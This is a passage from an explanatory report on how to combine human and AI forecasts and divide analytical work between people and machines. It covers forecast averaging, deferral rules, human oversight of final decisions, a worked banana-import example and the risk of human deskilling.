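| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average disagreement | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Combination value | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

When the models were given the existing forecast, the value of combining their forecasts with it fell by 53%. The models' forecasts probably moved toward the existing one, which improved their scores but removed some of the disagreement that had corrected the existing forecast's errors. The models would have ranked higher on a leaderboard, but a company that already had the existing forecast would have gained less from them.

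An earlier experiment produced a similar result. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the original human and machine forecasts produced even more accurate forecasts.

### How strong the evidence is

Tiwari's models were small and could not search for news, so the study does not measure what the best current systems would add. It is surprising that Tiwari's models helped at all, since their knowledge ended months before the forecasts were due and traders could read that day's news. They may have helped by giving a sensible base rate for the type of event when a small crowd had not.

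The researchers also produced the models' forecasts after the events, so outcomes could have leaked into the models' training data. They required each model's stated training cutoff to be at least 31 days before the forecast date, but stated cutoffs are not always reliable, and a gain from recalled outcomes would be indistinguishable from a real gain from combining forecasts. The results by participation are some evidence against leakage. Models recall famous events best, so leakage should have produced the largest gains on the questions with the most participation, but the gains there were the smallest.

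A later test on 1,173 held-out questions from after 26 February 2026 was inconclusive. The combination improved the Brier score by 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. This estimate is close to the main result, but the questions covered only 947 separate events, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,800.

Other backtests found small gains, including one that combined the AIA Forecaster's predictions with market prices. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues gave a human crowd's forecasts four times the weight of their system's, which improved the Brier score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146. They had chosen the weights on a separate set of questions, which makes the result more convincing.

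### Fitted weights and simple averages

Equal weights are hard to beat in practice, even though the best weights are rarely equal. Wang and colleagues call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because equal weights need no estimation, while fitted weights also reflect luck in past results, as in the four-question example. Clemen and Winkler (1986) add that more data makes fitted weights more stable only if the forecasters' errors keep following the same pattern. When the pattern changes, a shorter record may be better. This is a serious problem with AI systems, because a builder may replace the model before enough questions have resolved to fit its weight.

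Simple averaging fails if one forecaster is much better than the other. By the formula above, an average of two forecasts beats the better one only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the average squared disagreement. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and 20 language models judged new business ventures. Combining the best person with the best model gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone, possibly for this reason. Larger groups also did worse than the best model. However, the researchers identified that model from the results, so someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse one.

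Fitted weights did much better in a larger study. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, divided language models on ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker models could together match the best model in their group. With fitted weights, 28% of 1,121 pairs did so, compared with 6% with simple averages. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but that figure overstates their success because the researchers picked out the successful pairs using the test results. They also split the data at random rather than by date, so related questions could appear in both halves. Tiwari's procedure is closer to what a forecaster could do in real time.

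Another weakness of weighted averages is that, when the weights are positive and add up to one, the result always lies between the forecasts, even if the evidence justifies a more extreme one. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each reach 70% from completely separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both had relied on the same evidence, 70% would be right. Recalibrating after combining, as Tiwari's procedure does, can correct some of this shortfall if the shortfall is consistent. Peng and colleagues' weights did not have to add up to one, so their combined forecast could also fall outside the range of the individual forecasts.

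### Testing whether people know something the algorithm does not

As AI systems reach the accuracy of professionals, companies also need to know what the human forecast adds to the machine's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains that comparing the accuracy of the two does not answer this. A doctor may be less accurate than an algorithm overall but still notice something about the patient that is not in the algorithm's data.

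*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a test for whether an expert uses information that the available algorithms do not capture. The test sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm's predictions have a covariance with the outcome larger than a small tolerance, so the algorithms cannot be used to tell which cases in a group are more likely to have the outcome. If the expert's judgements still predict the outcome within a group, the expert is using such information. A formula that includes those judgements can then predict the outcome more accurately than any of the algorithms.

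They applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that detect a collapsed lung. Radiologists were no more accurate overall than the algorithms. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms gave a positive result. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly classified 89 of the 106 as positive and 18 of the 42 as negative.

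Deferral, which hands the whole decision to this radiologist, would prevent 18 false alarms in the group but miss 17 real cases, so the number of errors would hardly change. A formula that outputs probabilities can still use the radiologist's answers, because a patient in this group has a 72% chance of having the condition, which rises to 79% if the radiologist says Yes and falls to 49% if the radiologist says No.

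The result has two weaknesses. Five other radiologists set the correct answers by majority vote, so the radiologists being tested may have beaten the algorithms partly because they shared their colleagues' habits. The tested radiologists also saw only the X-rays and had no information that the algorithms lacked, so a better algorithm might find whatever they noticed.

In another task, people and algorithms predicted from photographs whether groups had escaped from a puzzle room. The best algorithm was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of people 67.3%, but among photographs that the algorithm rated alike, the human predictions still helped to predict which groups had escaped. The algorithm used 33 measured features, such as the number of people and their ages, while the people saw the whole photograph. People might add less to a model that could view the photographs.

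The same test would work for forecasting. An analyst could take all the questions to which an AI system gave about 60% and check whether those with higher human forecasts resolved Yes more often.

### When people and machines are equally accurate

If a human team and an AI team have the same Brier score, the best weighted average of their forecasts gives each team equal weight. If their forecasts also differ by 10 percentage points on every question, averaging them would improve the Brier score by 0.0025. The near-tie between Metaculus's Pros and the best AI systems therefore does not make either redundant. How much each adds to the other depends on how much their forecasts disagree, which the difference in their scores does not measure.

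That disagreement may be shrinking. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate language models make forecasts closer to those of human crowds. Some of this convergence is unavoidable, since forecasts that approach the true probabilities also approach each other. But people's forecasts may also move toward the machines'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many forecasters consult privately, which could make their errors more alike without anyone noticing.

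## Rules for dividing an analysis between people and machines

A weighted average combines two forecasts, but most of an analysis comes before or after the forecast, when somebody has to choose the question, find the evidence, check the result and act on it. Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed several rules for dividing this work between people and machines. Most assumed that the machine would do one or two steps and a person would do the rest. Forecasting systems now do most of the steps, and some of the older rules fit this change better than others.

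### Giving each task to whoever does it better

The oldest of these rules is to give each task to whichever side does it better. It comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the report, people were better than the machines of the time at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once.

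The list is more out of date than the rule. Language models can now find relevant facts in hundreds of documents and generalize from them, which are two of the six strengths the list assigns to people. Fitts and his colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do", and in 1962 Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The rule still works if somebody compares people and models again whenever the models change. But it applies to each task separately, and automating one task can make another harder. For example, when a system does the research, the person checking the forecast no longer learns the evidence by gathering it.

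When machine time is cheap, a person's time is worth paying for only where it improves the result. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast that cited 212 sources. Economists might object that a worker who is worse at everything can still be useful because the better worker's time is limited, but this argument does little for human analysts when more machine time can be bought so cheaply.

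### A level of automation for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the levels in between, the machine might recommend an option, act once a person approves, or act unless a person objects in time. For example, a forecasting team could let software search freely, require a forecaster to approve its probabilities, and bar it from trading.

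Designers should first consider the effects on people, including their workload, how well they understand what is happening, whether they become complacent and whether they keep their skills. They should then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested several levels of automation on a control task in which conditions kept changing. While the machine worked normally, people performed best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, recovery was harder if people had been taken out of that stage. Performance was significantly worse when people and the machine came up with options jointly than when either did so alone. This is a reason to be cautious about brainstorming scenarios with a chatbot, although the task was very different from forecasting.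 Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems.

Language models also make the stages of an analysis harder to separate. In Murphy's search loop, the model revises its probability and chooses its next search in the same step, so an early misjudgement affects which evidence it finds. A person who approves only the final probability has therefore let the machine choose the evidence too. Levels of automation are still useful where software can enforce limits on what a system does, such as publishing a forecast or spending money.

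### Formulas and broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl concluded that people can collect the evidence but a formula should usually combine it.

He allowed an exception for rare, decisive facts. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor knows he has just broken his leg, the doctor should disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and their effect is obvious without data.

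Forecasters can easily overuse this exception. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can overrule a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. An organization can find out fairly quickly whether its forecasters do the same, because broken-leg edits are large. Suppose forecasters keep changing a system's 90% to 10%, and the event fails to happen in 70% of these cases. Each right edit improves the Brier score by 0.80 and each wrong one worsens it by 0.80, so the average gain is 0.32. This gain reaches twice its standard error after about 21 such edits, whereas edits of 10 percentage points would require hundreds.

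In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes gave people a larger role, arguing that they are good at choosing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. Even crude weights can beat human judgement. In the Oregon admissions data, a formula that weighted every variable equally had a correlation of 0.48 with teachers' later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee. The best possible weights reached 0.54, so most of the accuracy came from choosing the right variables.

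Language models don't fit either division neatly. They choose their own variables and weigh them by something closer to judgement than to a fixed formula. When Murphy made a model update its forecasts by a formal rule, the forecasts got worse. Meehl's case for formulas therefore applies more clearly to the software that averages and recalibrates the models' answers than to the models themselves, which can give a different answer each time.

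Machines can now find decisive facts that people miss. Two AI systems, for example, spotted the former admiral's run for Congress, which Metaculus members had missed. The broken-leg exception should therefore apply to any decisive fact that others can verify, whether a person or a machine finds it.

### Deferral and its costs

Deferral divides cases instead of tasks between people and machines. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that a combined system makes the fewest errors if it passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. Similarly, in content moderation, an algorithm filters out posts that obviously break the rules, and people review the rest.

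An expert's time costs money, so the rule needs a further term. The machine should pass on a case if

Expert's chance of being right − machine's chance of being right ≥ *c*

where *c* is the cost of asking the expert divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose an analyst takes three hours at $80 an hour, or $240, and a wrong answer costs $2,000. Then *c* is 0.12. If the analyst would be right 75% of the time and the machine 70%, the machine should answer. If a wrong answer costs $20,000, *c* falls to 0.012 and the analyst should answer.

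Mozannar and Sontag train a model to apply the basic rule by giving it one output for each possible answer and another for deferring. The outputs add up to one, and the training penalty for each case is

Penalty = −ln(output for the correct answer) − *m* × ln(output for deferring)

where *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each output becomes proportional to the chance that the choice is right. If two answers have chances of 60% and 40% and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. Deferring has the highest output, so the machine passes on the case.

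A simpler method is to train the machine alone, estimate separately how often the expert is right, and compare the two. But a limited model trained this way can use up its capacity on cases the expert would handle better. In one of their examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. If the model trains on both groups, it probably separates neither well, but if it leaves the larger group to the expert, it can do as well as possible on the smaller one. A forecasting company might likewise focus on improving its system where its people are weak.

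A person can check the machine's answer instead of redoing the work. Suppose a check costs $40, and the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors but makes one in 20 of its correct answers wrong.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy | A check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 3.5 points | +11.5 points | $350 |
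| 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | +0.5 points | $8,000 |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points | −2.25 points | Never pays |

The same reviewer is useful with the weakest machine and harmful with the strongest. An organization can estimate both of the reviewer's rates by planting known errors in some of the machine's reports and leaving others unchanged.

Deferral adapts well to better machines because it doesn't assume that either people or machines are more accurate. If the machine is better on every case, it passes none to people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends deferral to several experts and to numerical predictions, so a company could in principle choose among a model, a regional specialist and a superforecaster. But the rule needs a record of how accurate people are on each kind of case, and forecasters answer few questions. When the forecasts are probabilities, choosing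 one also discards any information the other would have added to an average. Deferral is therefore more useful for deciding which questions a person should work on than for choosing between two finished forecasts.

### Who should have the final say

Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work, partly on the argument that good forecasters resist overreacting to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply, implying that the Federal Reserve had become much more likely to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signaled that it would stop, and they were right. However, the company chose this example itself, and the example compares people with a market rather than with an independent AI system, so it is better evidence of the danger of following the market than of the value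 of a human editor.

The opposite view is that human edits now mostly add error. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better than the person. One builder whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed said that adjusting a system's forecasts does more harm than good unless a lot of data justifies the change. He was talking about changes to software, but the same applies to a forecaster who raises 60% to 65% on a hunch.

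Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. If people and AI are both near that limit, editing a forecast can't improve it much, so the cheaper forecaster should do most of the forecasting.

No direct evidence supports either position. The clearest test would have strong forecasters edit a current AI system's forecasts on several hundred questions, then score both versions. Until that is done, human edits are easiest to justify when they correct a specific mistake, such as a misread deadline or a price in the wrong currency, and hardest to justify when they are small changes based on a general feeling. Even if human edits do add error on average, that doesn't justify letting a machine make the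 decision that depends on the forecast.

### One analysis, step by step

Suppose a fruit importer buys most of its bananas from a country still free of the fungus that threatens the Cavendish. To decide whether to pay for a second supplier, the importer wants to know how likely the fungus is to reach that country within a year.

| Step | Better performer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People, probably | The importer knows what it has to decide, but no test compares the two |
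| Fixing the resolution rule | Unknown | Some systems read rules too loosely, but nobody has compared drafts by people and machines |
| Research | Machines for breadth, people for some sources | Builders' and forecasters' accounts |
| Base rates | Unknown | Systems are fast but sometimes choose the wrong comparison |
| Probability | About equal | Metaculus's 2026 contests between Pros and systems |
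| Updating | Machines for frequency, unknown for quality | The Metaculus Cup rewards frequent updates |
| Checking | Unknown | AI reviewers found many of the flaws that experts found in two AI-written papers |
| Decision | People | They hold the values and bear the responsibility |

*Choosing the question.* A single probability often doesn't help much with a decision. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. Low prices make this practical, since 20 forecasts about different suppliers, routes and dates would cost $160 at $8 each. A system can suggest the questions, but someone at the importer has to say which answers could change the company's plans.

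*Fixing the resolution rule.* The importer must decide whether the fungus counts as having "reached" a country when a laboratory suspects it or only when the government confirms it. Such details can matter more than the choice of forecaster. For Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. A sensible division is for the machine to draft the rule and a person to test it against awkward cases.

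Machines should search first because they are much faster at research. A system can read every plant-health bulletin in Spanish, and people can then add to what it finds by, for example, telephoning a grower. A builder told Dhawka and colleagues that when he looked for the best data himself, he found that his system had missed it, even when the system had identified the data as useful. Others complained that their systems skipped easy checks, relied on biased sources or lost details as one model summarized another's work. De Neufville expects problems with reading web pages to be fairly easy to fix, so people's advantage in finding data may not last.

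*Base rates.* Suppose, using invented figures, that the fungus reaches two of the 40 unaffected exporting countries in a typical year, a rate of 5%. Among the five that border an infected country, it reaches one each year, a rate of 20%. A machine can calculate both rates in seconds, so the difficult part is choosing the right comparison. Dawes would give that choice to people. No test shows that people still make it better than machines do, so the importer should ask the system for several comparisons and examine why they differ.

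If a decision is important enough to justify paying for two forecasts, a human forecaster and an AI system can each estimate the probability without seeing the other's estimate, and a formula can combine them. For a minor decision, the system's estimate is enough.

Software can reread the news every morning, update its forecast, and alert a person only when the forecast moves by, say, five points. The person can then check whether the news contains new evidence or only repeats an old report. Little is known about whether systems change their forecasts by the right amount, because FutureEval does not require updates.

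Most builders review only the forecasts that look odd, which misses errors that the system and the crowd share. One builder in Dhawka and colleagues' study also warned that AI-generated forecasts now influence the crowd forecast, making it less useful as a check. No one can read everything either, since one system produced about 10 megabytes of logs per forecast. The importer could instead ask which few facts would change the forecast most and have a person open the sources for those facts.

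Suppose the second supplier costs $400,000 and would prevent a $5 million loss if the fungus arrived. Judged on average cost alone, signing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 400,000 / 5,000,000, or 8%. If the system estimates 30% and the forecaster 25%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, and more work on the estimate would be wasted. If they estimate 10% and 6%, their estimates lead to different decisions, so the importer should pay for further analysis.

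The importer has to decide how much risk it can bear and what it owes to growers who depend on it, because the 8% threshold leaves these out. If the decision goes badly, the importer's managers have to answer to owners and staff, which a forecasting system can't do for them. They also need to ask about causes, because the chance of a shortage if the importer signs a second supplier may look high simply because importers sign when they expect trouble. After reading a draft of Alexander's post, which gave a similar example about election candidates, FutureSearch added a feature for forecasting the effect of a choice.

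### Long-range and one-off questions

The importer may also want to know whether the Cavendish will fall below half of world banana exports by 2034. If it doesn't, the question can't be resolved until the deadline. Deferral is little help because nobody knows how likely the person or the machine is to be right. Meehl's rule is no easier to apply, since it requires past outcomes showing that the formula works.

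Astral Codex Ten describes how hard it is to know when to trust a machine's forecast. Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is investing heavily in this outcome, did not accept the forecasts. He argued that the question was unlike those on which the systems had been tested, and that AI experts had sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

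His reasons are plausible, but anyone could use them to justify ignoring almost any unwelcome long-range forecast. The systems' agreement is also weak evidence, because they may rely on similar models and sources. A record of similar questions would help only slowly. If the true chance is 1%, it takes about 100 independent questions for the average advantage of a 1% forecast over a 5% one to reach twice its standard error. The difference still matters, because a project worth funding at 5% may be a waste of money at 1%.

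A person can still judge the reasons behind a long-range forecast. FutureSearch explained its 7% forecast by citing the number of viruses that cause colds, the project's short timeline, the difficulty of getting people to use the treatments, and the lack of national data on colds. The last reason affects only whether anyone could prove that colds had halved. A donor who cares only about people's health would want it left out and should expect a somewhat higher figure. Noticing this requires understanding what the donor wants, but no special skill at forecasting.

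The importer can also ask about early signs that will be known within a year or two, such as whether a resistant variety is approved. Repeated misses on these questions would be a reason to distrust the 2034 forecast, though accurate answers would not prove it right. The importer can then compare its options under both the human and the machine forecast. If the same option is best under both, it does not need to know which forecast to trust. If not, it may prefer a choice that is easy to reverse, such as a short contract with a second supplier.

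### What forecasting organizations do

Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to drafting reports, but takes its topics from decision-makers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which took over the INFER forecasting site, collects crowd forecasts on policy questions, mainly for US officials. Its method relies on people to break a broad concern into questions whose answers can later be checked. It is unclear how much of this work it now gives to AI.

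AI forecasting firms automate more of the work. A FutureSearch customer types a question, and the system does all the work of producing a probability and an explanation. Astral Codex Ten recommends that people using an ordinary chatbot have it rewrite a vague question and get their approval before it forecasts. In both cases, people do most of their work before and after the forecast. AI firms also employ human forecasters. One of them, de Neufville at Preseen, thinks it is now an open question how much human supervision the systems need.

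People who build tournament systems supervise them lightly once they are running. In Dhawka and colleagues' study, two builders estimated that they spent at least half of their development time reading logs, but others spent only ten minutes a day or a couple of hours a month reviewing the output of running systems. That much review may be enough in a tournament, where a bad forecast loses points, but it would be risky for a client making a large decision.

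These practices are weak evidence for any of the rules. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and FutureSearch sells machine ones, so each has a commercial reason to divide the work as it does. Neither has published a comparison of its method with the alternatives.

### Losing the skill to check

People who stop making forecasts may lose the ability to notice a bad one. The 1951 report warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose some of their skill at flying by hand. It also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails.

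Medicine provides some evidence of this. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. There seems to be no similar study of forecasters.

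The loss could be harder to notice in forecasting. Experienced forecasters among the builders sometimes checked their systems by making their own forecasts and comparing the two. Someone who has only ever approved a machine's forecasts can't do this well. A junior analyst who never does the research may not learn to notice when a source is missing. As systems improve, their errors will probably become rarer and less obvious, so reviewers will get less practice at catching them.

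An organization can protect people's forecasting skill by having them forecast a random sample of questions without seeing the machine's answers. If each forecast takes three hours at $80 an hour, 100 questions a year would cost $24,000. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The forecasts would also supply the data needed to apply the other rules. They would show which kinds of question people still forecast more accurately than the machine, and how much weight to give people's forecasts when combining the two.
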